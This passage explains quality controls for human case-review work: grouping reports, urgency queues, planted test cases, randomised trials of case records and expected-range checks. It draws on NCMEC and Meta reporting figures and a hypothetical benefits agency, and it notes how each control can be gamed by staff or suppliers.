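*Grouping cases that share a cause* deals with surges like the one in San Francisco. NCMEC lets large platforms bundle reports about a single viral event, such as a widely shared meme, while keeping the details of every user and incident. Souras testified to Congress for NCMEC that Meta began bundling in March 2024 and that total reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, a drop NCMEC had expected.

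Much of such a fall comes from a new way of counting, but a manager could present it as better filtering. The share of reports that NCMEC classes as "informational" also fell, from about 50% to 22%, but NCMEC's *Briefly* cautions that better reports were not the only reason. An organisation should therefore publish the number of incidents as well as the number of groups. It should also check a few cases from each group, because some may be more urgent than others. For example, one car in a group of cars at dark traffic signals may have a fire engine behind it.

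*Separating queues by urgency* keeps many minor cases from delaying a serious one. In September 2025, Meta and NCMEC introduced a category for sexual messages to children without aggravating factors, which NCMEC was supposed to pass to police for information only. Meta later discovered that an error in NCMEC's software was still sending these reports straight to investigators, so the new category had no effect. According to Meta, correcting the error cut the number of reports investigators received about matters other than abuse images by about 45%.

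The obvious way to game this control is to mark everything urgent. But a narrow definition of "urgent" can exclude serious cases. NCMEC criticised Meta for failing on 11 occasions to escalate a child's suicidal thoughts, and Meta replied that NCMEC had asked it to concentrate on the most urgent cases. Routine cases can also build up. If reviewers can handle 60 claims an hour and 55 urgent ones arrive, a routine queue that receives ten an hour grows by five an hour. Its average waiting time may still look short if reviewers pick the newest claims, so managers should watch the age of the oldest claim.

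*Planted test cases* have known answers and are not identified as tests to the people or software handling them. The agency could plant copies of the two-income claim among incoming claims to see whether the system passes them on. This is useful for rare problems, since a type of claim that occurs once in 20,000 will probably not appear in an audit of 400. The agency could also plant claims in the reviewers' queue to measure how attentive the reviewers are. If they correctly decide 28 of 40, their success rate is 70%, with an interval of about 55% to 82%.

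Reviewers may learn to recognise test claims from old dates or odd names and take special care with them. A supplier that knows the tests can adjust its software to pass them. The people who write the test claims can also make them too easy. Test claims should therefore come from real past files with changed details, and the agency should replace them often. The agency also has to remove each test claim before the payment system acts on it.

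*Comparing versions of the hand-over record* can show whether it contains too much or too little. The agency assigns claims at random to two versions, such as a compact record like the one for claim 2207 and a full file like the one with its list of six discrepancies. It then compares the share of correct decisions, the time they took and how often reviewers had to look for something the record left out.

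If the agency measured only speed, the trial would favour the wrong record, because a reviewer who saw just the payslip could approve the claim in 20 seconds. People who prefer one version can also stop the trial on a day when that version happens to be ahead, or report only a measure on which it did better. The agency should choose its main measure and the number of claims before the trial starts, and the auditors who judge the decisions should not know which version the reviewer saw.

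An organisation can compare its rate of unresolved cases with an expected range, a method that comes from medicine. Cytology laboratories, which examine cells for signs of disease such as cancer, have a category for samples that are neither clearly normal nor clearly abnormal. A laboratory that uses this category too often leaves doctors without an answer, while one that hardly uses it may be forcing doubtful samples into a definite category. Laboratories can check for both problems by comparing their rates with the range expected for similar patients.

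Suppose most of the agency's offices pass on 4% to 8% of their claims. An office that passes on 1% may be averaging conflicting income figures instead of passing those claims on, and one that passes on 15% may have a local employer whose returns are always late. A rate outside the usual range is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that anything is wrong. A small office can fall outside the range by chance, since an office with a true rate of 6% will usually pass on between 2 and 11 of its next 100 claims.

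Once managers treat the range as a target, an office above it at 9% can get back inside by deciding a few doubtful claims itself. It then passes on too few doubtful claims, but its rate no longer shows a problem. An office can also pass on the expected number of claims but choose the wrong ones. The agency would discover either problem only by auditing the claims the office closed.
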